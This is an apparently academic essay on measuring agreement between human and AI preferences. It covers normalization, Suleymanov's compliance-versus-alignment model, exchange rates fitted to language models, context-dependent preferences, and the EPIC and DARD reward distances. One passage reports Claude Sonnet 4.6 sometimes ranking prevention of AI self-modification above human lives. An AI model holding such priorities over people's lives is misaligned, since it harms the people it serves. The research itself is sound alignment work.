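Ng points out that Argenziano and Gilboa's Consistency axiom is plausible only if people care only about their own goods and no public good changes. We can lift this restriction by holding other people's utility fixed instead of their goods, but then consumer choices alone are no longer enough. Argenziano and Gilboa object that under Ng's majority axiom, it is an improvement to take a cent from someone who won't notice and give it to someone who will, which feels like deception. Ng replies that the same transfer is also an improvement under their own sum of utilities.

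A more basic objection to both is that detecting a difference is not the same as caring about it. A trained wine taster can find ten steps between two bottles where a novice finds one, but wouldn't necessarily gain ten times as much from the better bottle. The objection is stronger for an AI, because lowering the temperature would multiply its weight in the sum by four without changing how it ranks anything. Argenziano and Gilboa themselves say that society shouldn't necessarily make a change just because one person gains two steps and another loses one. Choices show how many steps there are, but counting every step equally requires an ethical axiom.

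### Separating alignment from compliance

An AI that acts for someone may also mix that person's preferences with its own. The economist Elchin Suleymanov has a model for this case. In the model of Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, an AI chooses as the human would with probability α and otherwise follows its own preferences. Both follow Luce's rule. If u now stands for the human's Luce values and v for the AI's, the probability that the AI picks x from a menu S is

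P(x, S) = α · u(x)/Σu + (1 − α) · v(x)/Σv

where the sums run over the menu. Suleymanov calls α the AI's compliance, and the similarity of u and v its alignment. A fully compliant AI with terrible preferences makes the same choices as a fully aligned one, but the two are not equally safe. If compliance slips a little, the aligned AI still does what the human wants, whereas the other may do a great deal of damage.

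An analyst who can observe both the human's choices and the AI's can usually separate the two quantities. The method relies on the fact that, under Luce's rule, the ratio between the probabilities of choosing x and y is the same on every menu that contains both. Luce called this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it concerns one chooser's probabilities and is not the social choice condition of the same name. A mixture of two different Luce rules generally violates this property.

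In one of Suleymanov's examples, the human picks x, y and z from the full menu with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the AI picks each with probability 1/3. Without z on the menu, the AI picks x with probability 7/15 and y with probability 8/15. A single Luce chooser would have kept x and y equal. The analyst measures the size of this violation by multiplying across the two menus:

(1/3)(8/15) − (1/3)(7/15) = 1/45

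The next step repeats the calculation with one factor from each party. Without z, the human picks x with probability 3/5 and y with probability 2/5, so taking the factors both ways round and adding gives

[(1/3)(2/5) − (1/3)(3/5)] + [(1/2)(8/15) − (1/3)(7/15)] = 2/45

Compliance is the first number divided by the second, or 1/2. This works because the cross-product is zero for any single Luce rule, so only the terms that mix u with v remain. These terms have a factor of α(1 − α) in the first number and 1 − α in the second. Subtracting the human's share from the AI's choices shows that the AI on its own would choose x, y and z in the ratio 1:2:3, the reverse of the human's order. If the AI's choices match the human's exactly, the method can't distinguish full compliance from full alignment.

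Often an analyst sees only the AI's choices, which stay exactly the same if u is swapped with v and α with 1 − α. Suleymanov proves that with at least four outcomes, apart from special cases, the analyst can still recover both utility functions but can't tell which is the human's. In a second example, solving for the value of one outcome gives three candidates, 2, 4/5 and 263/196. The last is ruled out because it implies a compliance level that doesn't fit the other outcomes. The analyst can use the two unlabeled utility functions to calculate a symmetric score such as Pearson correlation, but not to work out what the human loses.

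In Suleymanov's model, an AI is aligned if v = λu for some positive λ, meaning that its Luce values are a constant multiple of the human's. Taking logarithms turns Luce values into Bradley-Terry scores, and the condition becomes ln v = ln u + ln λ. If we read those scores as utilities, the AI's utilities can have a different zero from the human's but must have the same unit. The AI in the table above has v = u⁴, up to a constant factor. It ranks x, y and z as the human does, with the same ratios of utility differences, but counts as misaligned because it is more decisive.

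Whether this is a fault depends on why the human picks y 27% of the time. If those choices are mistakes, an AI that nearly always picks x serves the human better than a perfect imitator would. If the human sometimes wants y, the decisive AI ignores part of what the human wants, and the strict definition correctly excludes it. An analyst who regards the noise as error can use Suleymanov's method to recover u and v, then calculate the Pearson correlation of their logarithms. This correlation is 1 for the decisive AI and −0.96 for the AI whose own values are in the ratio 1:2:3.

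### Exchange rates inside one language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted Thurstone's model to 23 language models released before 2025. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a 10% fall in global poverty, and had each model choose between pairs of them, generally presenting each pair ten times in each order. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle in which the model preferred x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the expected utility of its prizes, which is some evidence that choice frequencies and gambles measure the same thing in these models.

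Their best-known result concerns exchange rates. For each good X, such as lives saved in a given country, they fitted a curve to the model's utility for N units:

U(N units of X) = a ln N + b

Setting the two curves equal and solving for N gives the number of units of one good the model would trade for a given amount of another. By this method, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would give up roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

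Both curves describe GPT-4o's preferences, so the exchange rate between Americans and Japanese is not an interpersonal comparison. Multiplying all of GPT-4o's utilities by k and adding t turns each a into ka and each b into kb + t, which leaves the solution for N unchanged. The rate describes which trades GPT-4o would make, not how much the people concerned value their own lives or what anyone ought to trade. Because an exchange rate is a pure number, we can also compare GPT-4o's with another model's or a person's without a shared unit of utility.

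Other parts of the analysis compare utilities across models, where normalization matters, but the paper's account of the fitting procedure doesn't specify a zero or a unit. To show that larger models have more similar preferences, Mazeika and colleagues report rising cosine similarity, which depends on the zero, and a shrinking standard deviation between neighbouring models' utilities, which depends on both the zero and the unit. Both measures pass the rescaling test if the fit applies variance normalization. Otherwise, some of the reported convergence could reflect the choice of scale. The exchange rates have a smaller version of this problem. The analysis drops any good whose curve has a mean squared error above 0.05, and doubling a model's utilities would quadruple that error, so the unit affects which goods appear in the results.

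Some of the robustness checks can't detect a change of scale. For two models, the utilities fitted at different temperatures correlated above 0.99. This shows that the pattern of preferences is stable, but the Pearson correlation would be just as high if a lower temperature had doubled every gap between utilities.

### One model in five contexts

Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's utilities as properties of that model. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying the task during which models made choices. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama-3.3-70B. The models chose either with no context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

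About half the choices compared outcomes from a set of 50, in areas such as human life, money, animals and the AI's own survival. The overall ranking was similar across contexts, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.96, but 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given region for six of the seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video script, and for none in the other contexts.

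Exchange rates varied more across the five contexts. Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to 0 and define the exchange rate between outcomes A and B as |μ(A)/μ(B)|. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was on average 2.47 times the lowest across the five models. This ratio ranged from 1.69 for the smallest Llama to 3.68 for Claude.

This exchange rate divides one utility by another, with "no change" as the zero, whereas Mazeika and colleagues solve for equal utility. Their method uses only a point of indifference, which is the same under any increasing transformation of the utilities. The division uses a ratio of differences, so it depends on the assumed shape of the noise. Rescaling all the utilities still leaves the ratios unchanged. If a Reddit post merely made a model less decisive, every μ would shrink by the same factor, so this can't explain the shifts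 in the ratios.

The 2.47 figure needs careful interpretation because the highest of five noisy estimates exceeds the lowest even when nothing real has changed. A typical shift between two contexts was smaller, at 1.55-fold. Ratios also become very large when the denominator is close to "no change", which helps explain why the most extreme 5% of pairs shifted at least 38-fold on average. But noise is unlikely to explain all of the variation. In a companion experiment where models compared countries on traits such as "better vibes", changing the context significantly altered Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 37% of tests, compared with 10% for paraphrasing the question and 5% for changing the temperature.

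Trhlik and colleagues can't tell whether a new context changes what a model prefers or only its guess about what the user expects. Either way, someone who wants to score how well an AI's preferences match a person's in drafting news articles should fit the AI's utilities to choices it makes while drafting them.

### Forced answers and incomplete preferences

All of these experiments make the model answer A or B. When a model has no clear preference, it often picks the same letter whichever outcome that letter stands for. GPT-4o tended to pick A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick B. Mazeika and colleagues average the answers over both orders, which turns such answers into an even split, and they interpret the split as indifference. They support this by showing that averaging makes the fitted utilities better at predicting choices not used in the fit.

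An even split can also mean that the agent has no ranking of the two outcomes. Slightly improving one outcome helps distinguish this from indifference. Suppose someone splits evenly between a job in Rome and a job in Oslo, and picks the Rome job with an extra €100 over the original Rome job 95% of the time. If they were indifferent between the two original jobs, Bradley-Terry predicts they would also pick the improved Rome job over the Oslo job 95% of the time. If they still split evenly between the improved Rome job and the Oslo job, no set of scores fits all three frequencies, and the likelier explanation is that they can't compare the jobs. Mazeika and colleagues use a model's average decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, the ability to rank every pair of outcomes. The proxy is loose because an agent with complete preferences can look indecisive if it is indifferent between many outcomes.

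People who label training data face the same forced choice. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that someone who must choose between options they can't compare will look irrational to an AI that learns from their choices, because they may choose differently next time. The AI then mistakes a gap in the person's preferences for an error.

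If an agent can't rank some pairs of options, we can represent its preferences with a set of utility functions but not with a single one. Suppose the human in the running example can't rank b against c or d, so any utility for b between 7 and 9.5 is acceptable. The Pearson correlation with AI A then ranges from 0.84 to 0.92, and Kendall's tau from −0.2 to 0.2. Reporting these ranges is more accurate than choosing a value for b on the human's behalf.

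### Preferences and mistakes

Every fit described so far assumes that agents tend to choose what they prefer. Some assumption of this kind is needed. In 2018 the AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences if nothing is assumed about how an agent turns its preferences into actions. A chess player who loses might be a poor player who wants to win or a skilled one who wants to lose. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one.

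The Bradley-Terry formula gives a simple example of this result. Reversing the signs of both β and u leaves β·u the same, so a human who picks x over y 73% of the time could prefer x and pick y by mistake 27% of the time, or prefer y and pick x by mistake 73% of the time. Analysts rule out the second reading by requiring β to be positive. Few would dispute this assumption about the agent, but it can't be inferred from the choices.

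The assumption also concerns each party separately, so it doesn't relate the size of one party's gains to the other's. However, the philosopher Donald Davidson's account of interpretation raises the question of whether attributing preferences to someone already involves comparing them with one's own. A mistake about the scale would leave the correlation of 1 in the table unchanged, but getting the sign wrong for only the AI's utilities would change it to −1.

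## Scoring agreement in strength of preference

Once we have utilities for both parties, we can score how far they agree about the strength of their preferences. The usual score is the Pearson correlation, and its general form lets some outcomes count more than others. Give each outcome x an outcome weight p(x), with all the weights adding up to 1, and write E for the weighted average, so that E(u) = Σ p(x)·u(x). The standard deviation σ(u) is the square root of E[(u − E(u))²]. Then

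ρ = E[(u − E(u)) · (w − E(w))] / [σ(u) · σ(w)]

Equal weights give the figures from the running example, 0.84 for AI A and 0.22 for AI B.

### Correlation as an angle

We can picture each party's utility function as an arrow with one coordinate for each outcome. We subtract the party's mean utility from each coordinate, then multiply the result by √p(x). The correlation is the cosine of the angle θ between the two arrows. *Metric distances derived from cosine similarity and Pearson and Spearman correlations* (van Dongen and Enright, 2012) explains this for equal weights. Rescaling a party's utilities can change the length of its arrow but not its direction. The angle is 0° for identical preferences and 180° for exactly reversed ones. It is 33° between the human and AI A, and 77° between the human and AI B.

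To get a distance, apply variance normalization to both functions and call the results U and W. As the recipe from Zegers and ten Berge implies, the correlation is 1 minus half their mean squared difference, so

E[(U − W)²] = 2 − 2ρ

The distance between the normalized functions is the square root of this, which runs from 0 to 2. Halving it gives the Pearson distance, which runs from 0 to 1:

D = ½√(2 − 2ρ) = √((1 − ρ)/2)

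This also equals sin(θ/2). It is 0.28 for A and 0.62 for B, which is 1 minus their scores from Sourbut and colleagues' formula. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, prove that it does not change when the two parties are rescaled separately, and they use it as the last step of EPIC, their distance between reward functions.

Some authors use the name "Pearson distance" for 1 − ρ, without the square root. *Pearson Distance is not a Distance* (2019) shows that this version can make a detour shorter than the direct route. Suppose an AI's correlation with the human is 0, and a second AI has a correlation of 0.7 with each of them. Without the root, the direct distance is 1 and the detour through the second AI is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. With the root and the division by 2, the direct distance is 0.71 and the detour is 0.77. The version with the root never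 makes a detour shorter than the direct route, which is useful when the human's time is expensive. If a cheaper stand-in for the human is within 0.1 of the real person, an AI's distance from the person is at most 0.1 more than its distance from the stand-in.

The angle θ also measures how often the two parties would disagree about small changes to a gamble over the five outcomes. If we shift a little probability between the outcomes, with every direction of change equally likely, the parties disagree about whether the change is an improvement with probability θ/180°, which is 18% for A and 43% for B.

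Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *Toward Case-Based Preference Elicitation*, first presented in 1998, wanted software to guess a new user's preferences from those of the most similar earlier user. They defined the distance between two users as the probability that they would disagree about how to rank two gambles drawn at random from all possible ones. In a follow-up, *Similarity Measures on Preference Structures, Part II*, Ha, Haddawy and Miyamoto (2013) estimated this probability by simulation. To generate a random gamble over n outcomes, the computer draws n − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1 and sorts them. These numbers divide the interval from 0 to 1 into n gaps, whose lengths are the probabilities of the outcomes.

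### Whether normalizing compares the parties

Variance normalization gives the human's and the AI's utilities the same spread. A critic could object that this treats their preferences as equally strong, which is the comparison of units that the score was supposed to avoid.

But we can get the same information without choosing a unit for the AI. Among all rescalings k·w + t of the AI's utilities, with k at least 0, we find the one that best fits the human's utilities. If ρ is positive, the remaining mean squared error is 1 − ρ² of the human's variance, which is 29% for A and 95% for B. Because this calculation considers every possible unit for the AI, it doesn't assume that any of them equals the human's. Variance normalization is a quicker way to get the same answer, and like range normalization it only picks one representative of each party's preferences.

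We compare the human's and the AI's units only when we add their normalized utilities. On the range-normalized scale, the human's utilities for outcomes a to e are 0, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and AI A's are 0, 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The sums are 0 for a, the catastrophe, and 1.7 for each of the other outcomes. If we double A's utilities, b has the highest sum, and if we halve them, e does. The correlation between the human's and A's utilities is 0.84 in all three cases.

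Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, distinguish three things people might mean when they normalize. They might believe that everyone's best and worst outcomes really are equally far apart. They might accept that some people have stronger preferences but think it unfair to let them dominate the result. Or they might believe that there is no fact about whose preferences are stronger, and want a common scale only to reach an equitable agreement. All three are reasons to put people on a common scale when combining their preferences, but an agreement score between two parties doesn't combine their preferences.

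Even if both parties accepted the normalized numbers as showing who cares more, their agreement would not establish that the numbers do show this. *How We May Have Been Misled into Believing in the Interpersonal Comparability* (Narens and Luce, 1983) shows that such agreement can arise without any real comparability. In its model, each of two people has a guess at the other's utility function and uses it to judge whose utility is higher. The first person can apply any increasing function to the second's utilities and announce the resulting comparisons. The second can then adopt those comparisons and adjust their own guess to fit. The two now agree about every case, but they would have agreed just as fully if the first person had picked a different function.

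*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) uses normalization both ways. The researchers asked 26 people an average of about 40 questions each about what the US system for allocating donor hearts should achieve. They gave each person a utility function that multiplies each of six goals, such as years of life gained and survival on the waiting list, by a preference weight and adds up the results. These weights describe what the person wants and are separate from the outcome weights, which are part of the score. Multiplying all six preference weights by the same positive number leaves the person's preferences unchanged, so the researchers scale the weights to add up to 1, or sometimes so that their squares do. The choice between these two scalings makes no difference for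 one person.

To design a policy, Zilberstein and colleagues average the preference weights across people, which they note requires a common normalization. Suppose one person cares only about years of life and another cares equally about years of life and survival. If each person's weights add up to 1, the averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so years of life count three times as much as survival. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, the averages are 0.85 and 0.35, so they count 2.4 times as much. Zilberstein and colleagues report that current US policy achieves 66% of the utility that a planner with perfect foresight could achieve, and that their own policy achieves 95%. Both figures are calculated with the averaged weights, so both depend on the choice of normalization.

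### Average gaps and largest gaps

After normalizing, we still have to combine the gaps between the parties' utilities into one number. Suppose a new human's range-normalized utilities for five outcomes are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. AI C has 0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so it disagrees with the human a lot about one outcome. AI D has 0, 0.3, 0.7, 0.3 and 1, so it disagrees a little about three.

| Measure | AI C | AI D | Closer to the human |
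|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.08 | 0.12 | C |
| Largest gap | 0.4 | 0.2 | D |
| Pearson correlation | 0.89 | 0.90 | D, barely |

The split persists if we use variance normalization instead of range normalization. C still has the smaller average gap (0.36 against 0.38 for D), and D still has the smaller maximum gap (0.69 against 0.90 for C).

The two parties' values for any gamble can't differ by more than the largest gap, because a gamble's expected utility is an average over its outcomes. D's value for a gamble is always within 0.2 of the human's, while C's can be off by 0.4. However, this score depends on one estimated utility, which may be wrong. The average gap is less sensitive to one bad estimate, but a serious disagreement may barely change it when the list contains many harmless outcomes. Pearson correlation squares the gaps between variance-normalized utilities, so it penalizes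 one large gap more than several small ones with the same total. For an AI that could do serious damage, the largest gap is worth reporting alongside any average.

Ha and Haddawy ran into the same problem with rankings. In their example, Xaviera's favourite evening out is a blues pub, then a film, then a basketball game. Yvette prefers basketball, then the pub, then a film. Zelda's ranking is the reverse of Xaviera's. Yvette and Zelda are equally far from Xaviera if we add up the number of places each option moves, but Yvette is closer if we square those numbers before adding them. Ha and Haddawy left open which measure to use.

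Ha and colleagues report that a film recommender was more accurate when it used their chance-of-disagreement measure than when it used Pearson correlation. But choosing a film doesn't involve gambles, and without gambles their measure only counts the pairs of films that two users rank differently. The result therefore supports using a ranking score to recommend films, but is only weak evidence about which strength score to use for risky decisions.

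### Choosing the outcomes

The list of outcomes can matter more than the formula. Dropping the catastrophe from the running example, which lowers A's correlation with the human to −1, also raises B's from 0.22 to about 0.88. We can also keep the catastrophe and change its weight p, sharing the rest equally among the other four outcomes. A's correlation is then

ρ = (72.25p − 1.25) / (72.25p + 1.25)

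Here 72.25 is the squared gap between the catastrophe and the average of the other four outcomes, and 1.25 is the variance among those four.

| Weight on the catastrophe | AI A | AI B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.88 |
| 0.1% | −0.89 | 0.85 |
| 1% | −0.27 | 0.69 |
| 5% | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| 20% (equal weights) | 0.84 | 0.22 |
| 50% | 0.93 | 0.12 |

Duplicated outcomes can shift the weights unintentionally. If a list contains 25 versions of each tolerable outcome, differing only in details no party cares about, equal weighting gives the catastrophe a weight of 1/101. The scores are then those in the 1% row, where B looks much closer to the human than A does.

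Stuart Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison* points out that duplicates change the mean and variance but don't affect range normalization, because they don't change the best and worst options. Armstrong worries that irrelevant distinctions, such as the colour of the ink in a proposal, are impossible to keep out. Range normalization alone doesn't solve this for an agreement score, since an average gap still counts every duplicate, though the largest gap ignores them. For other scores, we can split an outcome's weight among its copies, which leaves every weighted average unchanged. Armstrong's companion post, *intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, similarly notes that sensitivity to duplicates is easier to accept if the options come with a measure, which serves as the weights here.

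A rare extreme outcome can make almost any two parties look aligned. Suppose we add a worse catastrophe, which the human and both AIs value at −100 on the scales in the original table. With equal weights, B's correlation with the human rises from 0.22 to 0.995, although B would still choose the original catastrophe over b. Even if the new outcome has a weight of only one in a thousand, the correlation is 0.59. Range normalization has the same weakness, because the new outcome stretches everyone's range, which shrinks the largest gap between B and the human from 0.7 to 0.06.

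A commenter on Armstrong's post objects that range normalization lets extremely far-fetched possibilities determine behaviour. Someone pointed out in reply that the range covers only the expected results of policies the agent could follow, which excludes many far-fetched possibilities. It makes sense to restrict an agreement score in the same way, by leaving out outcomes that the AI can't make more or less likely.

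Dominated outcomes, those that both parties like less than some other option, are harder to deal with. Adding a sixth outcome at the bottom of everyone's scale, with a utility of 0, raises A's correlation to 0.90 and B's to 0.52. If the AI chooses only between guaranteed outcomes and a better one is always available, it will never pick the new one, so the increase is misleading. If the new outcome could result from a risky action, the parties' shared dislike of it is real agreement, and the outcome should stay on the list.

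Pearson correlation also requires both parties' utilities for the same outcomes. Ha and colleagues discuss an experiment in which 44 students answered 42 questions about gambles on how long they would live. Correlating two students' answers would generally require both to have answered the same questions. Ha and colleagues instead average the chance of disagreement over all the utility functions that fit each person's answers.

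*Concepts of similarity for utility functions* (Back, 1986), an earlier and more abstract paper in economics, defined closeness between utility functions even when they cover different sets of choices, and matched it to closeness between the preferences themselves. This shows whether a sequence of preferences approaches a limit, but it doesn't determine a single number for how far apart two parties are.

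### Setting the weights

Any weights should apply to the whole list at once. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord contrast this broad approach with a narrow one that normalizes separately within each decision. The narrow approach can't show that a party cares more about one decision than about another. With two options per decision, range normalization would turn every preference into 1 against 0, so a strength score would reduce to Kendall's tau. Using narrow normalization to combine preferences can also lead to recommending A over B, B over C, and C over A.

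Equal weights are the simplest choice. Anyone can reproduce them, and an analyst can't adjust them to favour a particular AI. However, whoever writes the list then decides the weighting in effect, as the 25 versions of each tolerable outcome show. Equal weights work best when the list is designed with this in mind, for example with a fixed number of outcomes from each area of life.

We could also weight outcomes by how often we expect them to come up when people use the AI. This suits questions about everyday performance, such as whether an assistant will usually book the kind of flight its user wants. But it gives catastrophes almost no weight, and the frequencies depend on the AI's behaviour. An AI that wants a catastrophe may bring it about more often, so we would underestimate the risk if we took the frequencies from a well-behaved system's records.

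For example, Gleave and colleagues compared reward functions for an agent in a maze. When they took the weights from an expert's behaviour, a reward function called Mirage was only 0.00005 away from the true one, presumably because the expert spent little time where the two differed. The distance was 0.397 when the weights came from a mixture of expert and random behaviour. An agent trained on Mirage averaged about −30 points per attempt, compared with −5 for one trained on the true reward. Gleave and colleagues recommend weights that cover a broad range of plausible situations, including some that a good agent would avoid.

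Weighting outcomes by their stakes gives rare disasters enough weight, but an obvious way of doing it makes B look too well aligned. If we weight each outcome by how far the human's utility for it is from the human's mean, the catastrophe gets 50% of the weight, b gets only 1.5%, and B's correlation with the human rises from 0.22 to 0.71. B is dangerous because it would accept the catastrophe to avoid b, and these weights almost remove b from the comparison. Weighting each outcome by the human's or the AI's normalized distance from its own mean, whichever is larger, lowers B's correlation to −0.04, but then each AI has its own weights and their scores are harder to compare. Both methods also count stakes twice, since the correlation already gives more influence to outcomes far from the mean.

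A better approach is to start from expected frequencies and set a minimum weight for irreversible outcomes. The minimum depends on a judgement about what the score is for, so analysts should choose it before they see the results. If they can't agree on one, they can report the weight at which the verdict changes. In the running example, A is closer to the human if the catastrophe gets more than about 4.5% of the weight, and B is closer if it gets less.

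## From an agreement score to what the human would lose

An agreement score describes how similar two parties' preferences are. Someone who is thinking of letting an AI choose for them also wants to know how much they would lose. The usual measure is regret, which is the human's utility for the best available option minus their utility for the option the AI would pick. The unit of that difference is arbitrary, so we divide it by the difference between the human's own best and worst outcomes. If the AI picks y from a menu M,

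normalized regret = [max u over M − u(y)] / [max u − min u]

The denominator covers the whole list of outcomes, even when the menu is shorter.

Normalized regret passes the rescaling test. The zero and unit of the human's utility scale cancel, as they do in range normalization, and rescaling the AI's utilities doesn't change which option it picks. If the AI chooses noisily, we can average the human's loss over the AI's choice probabilities. Those probabilities don't depend on how we split the AI's fitted scores into utility and decisiveness.

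### Regret in the running example

The losses in this table are in the raw units of the human's 0-to-10 scale. Dividing them by 10 gives normalized regret.

| Options on offer | A's pick | Loss with A | B's pick | Loss with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five outcomes | b | 3 | e | 0 |
| Only a (the catastrophe) and b | b | 0 | a | 7 |
| Mean over all ten pairs | | 1.0 | | 0.7 |
| Largest loss over all ten pairs | | 3 | | 7 |

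When every outcome is available, normalized regret is 0.3 for A and 0 for B, because B's favourite outcome is also the human's. But B picks the catastrophe when b is the only alternative. Over the ten pairs, B has a lower mean loss than A but a higher maximum loss, so which AI is better depends on the menus it will face and how much the worst case matters.

Developers can miss such a problem if they test an AI on a single menu. Gleave and colleagues describe an agent that has learned a user's first choice correctly but has swapped the second and third. It goes to the right place until the first choice becomes unreachable, and then it heads for the user's least favourite.

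Regret is also asymmetric. The AI with utilities 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, which shares the human's ranking, causes no regret when it chooses between outcomes that are certain. But it prefers the earlier gamble (60% e, 40% the catastrophe) to b, so the human loses 1 unit out of 10. If the human chose instead, they would take b, and the AI would get 1 instead of 6. The human's normalized regret is 0.1 and the AI's is 0.5. These figures don't show that the AI would lose more than the human, because each is a share of that party's own range. Averaging such shares over several people requires the further assumption that everyone's range is equally important.

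Dividing regret by the range of the menu would be narrow normalization, and the mean over the ten pairs would again give only the information in Kendall's tau. Dividing by the range of the whole list avoids this. But if the worse catastrophe at −100 were added to the list, A's normalized regret when every outcome is available would fall from 0.3 to 0.03, although the human would still lose 3 units. Normalized regrets are therefore comparable only if they are calculated from the same list.

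### Bounding regret with an agreement score

One of the strength scores limits how much the human can lose. Let δ be the largest gap between the two parties' range-normalized utilities, N(u) and N(w), for gambles as well as outcomes. If the AI picks y when x was available, then N(w)(y) is at least N(w)(x), and so

N(u)(x) ≤ N(w)(x) + δ ≤ N(w)(y) + δ ≤ N(u)(y) + 2δ

The human's normalized regret is therefore at most 2δ. The largest gap for A is 0.3, so the human can lose at most 0.6 of their range when A chooses. The true maximum is 0.51, which comes from a choice between e for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of b and a 30% chance of the catastrophe. A values both options at 7, so it would choose the gamble if it were even slightly better, but the human values e at 10 and the gamble at 4.9.

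For B, the largest gap is 0.7, which gives a bound of 1.4. This bound is useless because regret never exceeds 1. B's actual maximum regret is 0.91. B is indifferent between the catastrophe for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of e and a 30% chance of b, but the human values the catastrophe at 0 and the gamble at 9.1. If the AI might face any possible gamble, A has the smaller maximum regret, which is consistent with its higher Pearson correlation.

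### Reward functions and potential shaping

A reward function R gives a reward R(s, a, s′) for each single step, in which an agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. Here a stands for an action, no longer for the catastrophe. An agent's return is the sum of its rewards, with each step's reward weighted γ times as much as the previous step's, where γ is below 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an agent prefers the policy with the higher expected return.

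We could treat each possible history as an outcome and its return as the utility. Listing every history is impractical, so researchers compare the reward functions directly, but then they have to deal with more arbitrariness than a zero and a unit. Potential shaping gives every state s a number Φ(s) and changes the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Suppose a robot can walk from its starting point to a door and on to a goal, where the task ends. Let γ be 0.5, and let Φ be 2 at the start, 10 at the door and 0 at the goal.

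| | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Step from start to door | 0 | 3 |
| Step from door to goal | 8 | −2 |
| Each step spent waiting at the start | 0 | −1 |
| Return from walking to the goal | 4 | 2 |
| Return from waiting forever | 0 | −2 |

The bonus for arriving in a state cancels the penalty for leaving it one step later, so shaping lowers every return by Φ(start), which is 2. Walking still beats waiting by 4. Yet the Pearson correlation between the two columns of single-step rewards is −0.65, so someone comparing raw rewards would wrongly conclude that the two robots have nearly opposite preferences.

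Designers use shaping to give an agent hints along the way. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that shaping never changes which policies are best, in any environment. Any other addition to the reward changes the best policies for some reward function in some environment. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping in which Φ is the same for every state.

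If we know the environment, even more reward functions are equivalent. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines another harmless change, called S′-redistribution. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 have the same expected value as rewards of 2 and 2, so switching between them doesn't change the expected value of any policy. Rewards for impossible steps can change freely. However long we watch an expert, we can't distinguish between reward functions that produce the same behaviour, but this is harmless if they also produce the same behaviour wherever we plan to use them.

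So a distance between two reward functions must pass a stricter version of the rescaling test. It must stay the same when we multiply each party's rewards by a separate positive constant and shape them with a separate potential function.

### EPIC and DARD

EPIC, published by Gleave and colleagues in 2020, first puts each reward function into a standard form without shaping. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving state s, over randomly drawn actions and next states, and let M̄ be the average of m over all states. The standard form is

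C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γM̄

Raising Φ(s) by 1 lowers the reward for every step out of s by 1. It also lowers m(s) by 1, and since the formula subtracts m(s), the two changes cancel. EPIC then takes the Pearson distance between the two standard forms, which removes any difference in their units.

The result depends on a coverage distribution, the probabilities that set how much each step counts. Gleave and colleagues found that for four learned reward functions in a maze, switching between three coverage distributions changed each distance by less than a factor of two and did not change the order of the distances. This did not hold for Mirage, a reward function they designed to make the method give a misleading result.

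EPIC doesn't use the rules of the environment, so it can reveal disagreements that a test in one environment would hide. Gleave and colleagues compare two reward functions that have the same best route through a small grid if the agent always moves as intended. The EPIC distance between them is 0.27. On a slippery floor, an agent with one of these reward functions would accept a penalty of 1 to keep away from a drop with a penalty of 4.

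Gleave and colleagues also prove a bound on regret. If an agent follows the best policy for the wrong reward function, its loss under the human's reward function R is at most

16K · ‖R‖₂ · D / (1 − γ)

Here D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖₂ measures the overall size of the rewards from their squares. Under either reward function's best policy, no step is ever more than K times as likely as it is under the coverage distribution. The guarantee shows that regret goes to zero as the distance does, but it is very loose. On a 10-by-10 grid with four actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 40,000. With that K and γ at 0.99, the bound is 64 million times ‖R‖₂ · D.

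The regret in the bound is also unnormalized. Multiplying R by 10 multiplies both sides by 10, so the choice of unit doesn't matter. But adding a large constant to every reward increases ‖R‖₂ without changing the regret or the distance, so the guarantee gets weaker even though the human's preferences are the same.

EPIC's averages include steps that can't happen, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward function gives more or less arbitrary rewards to such steps, because its training data contained none. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) proposed a replacement called DARD, which uses a model of the environment to sample plausible next states and then takes the Pearson distance as EPIC does. Like EPIC, DARD is unaffected by shaping and positive multipliers.

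In a simulated robot-arm task, EPIC gave a smaller distance from the true reward for a reward function learned from preference comparisons (0.165) than for one learned from direct reward labels (0.182). But agents trained on the first scored 33 on average, while those trained on the second scored 82. DARD ranked the two correctly, with distances of 0.064 and 0.050. DARD's distances still depend on the coverage distribution, and Wulfe and colleagues found that it works poorly where all neighbouring steps have nearly the same reward, because noise in the learned rewards then dominates.

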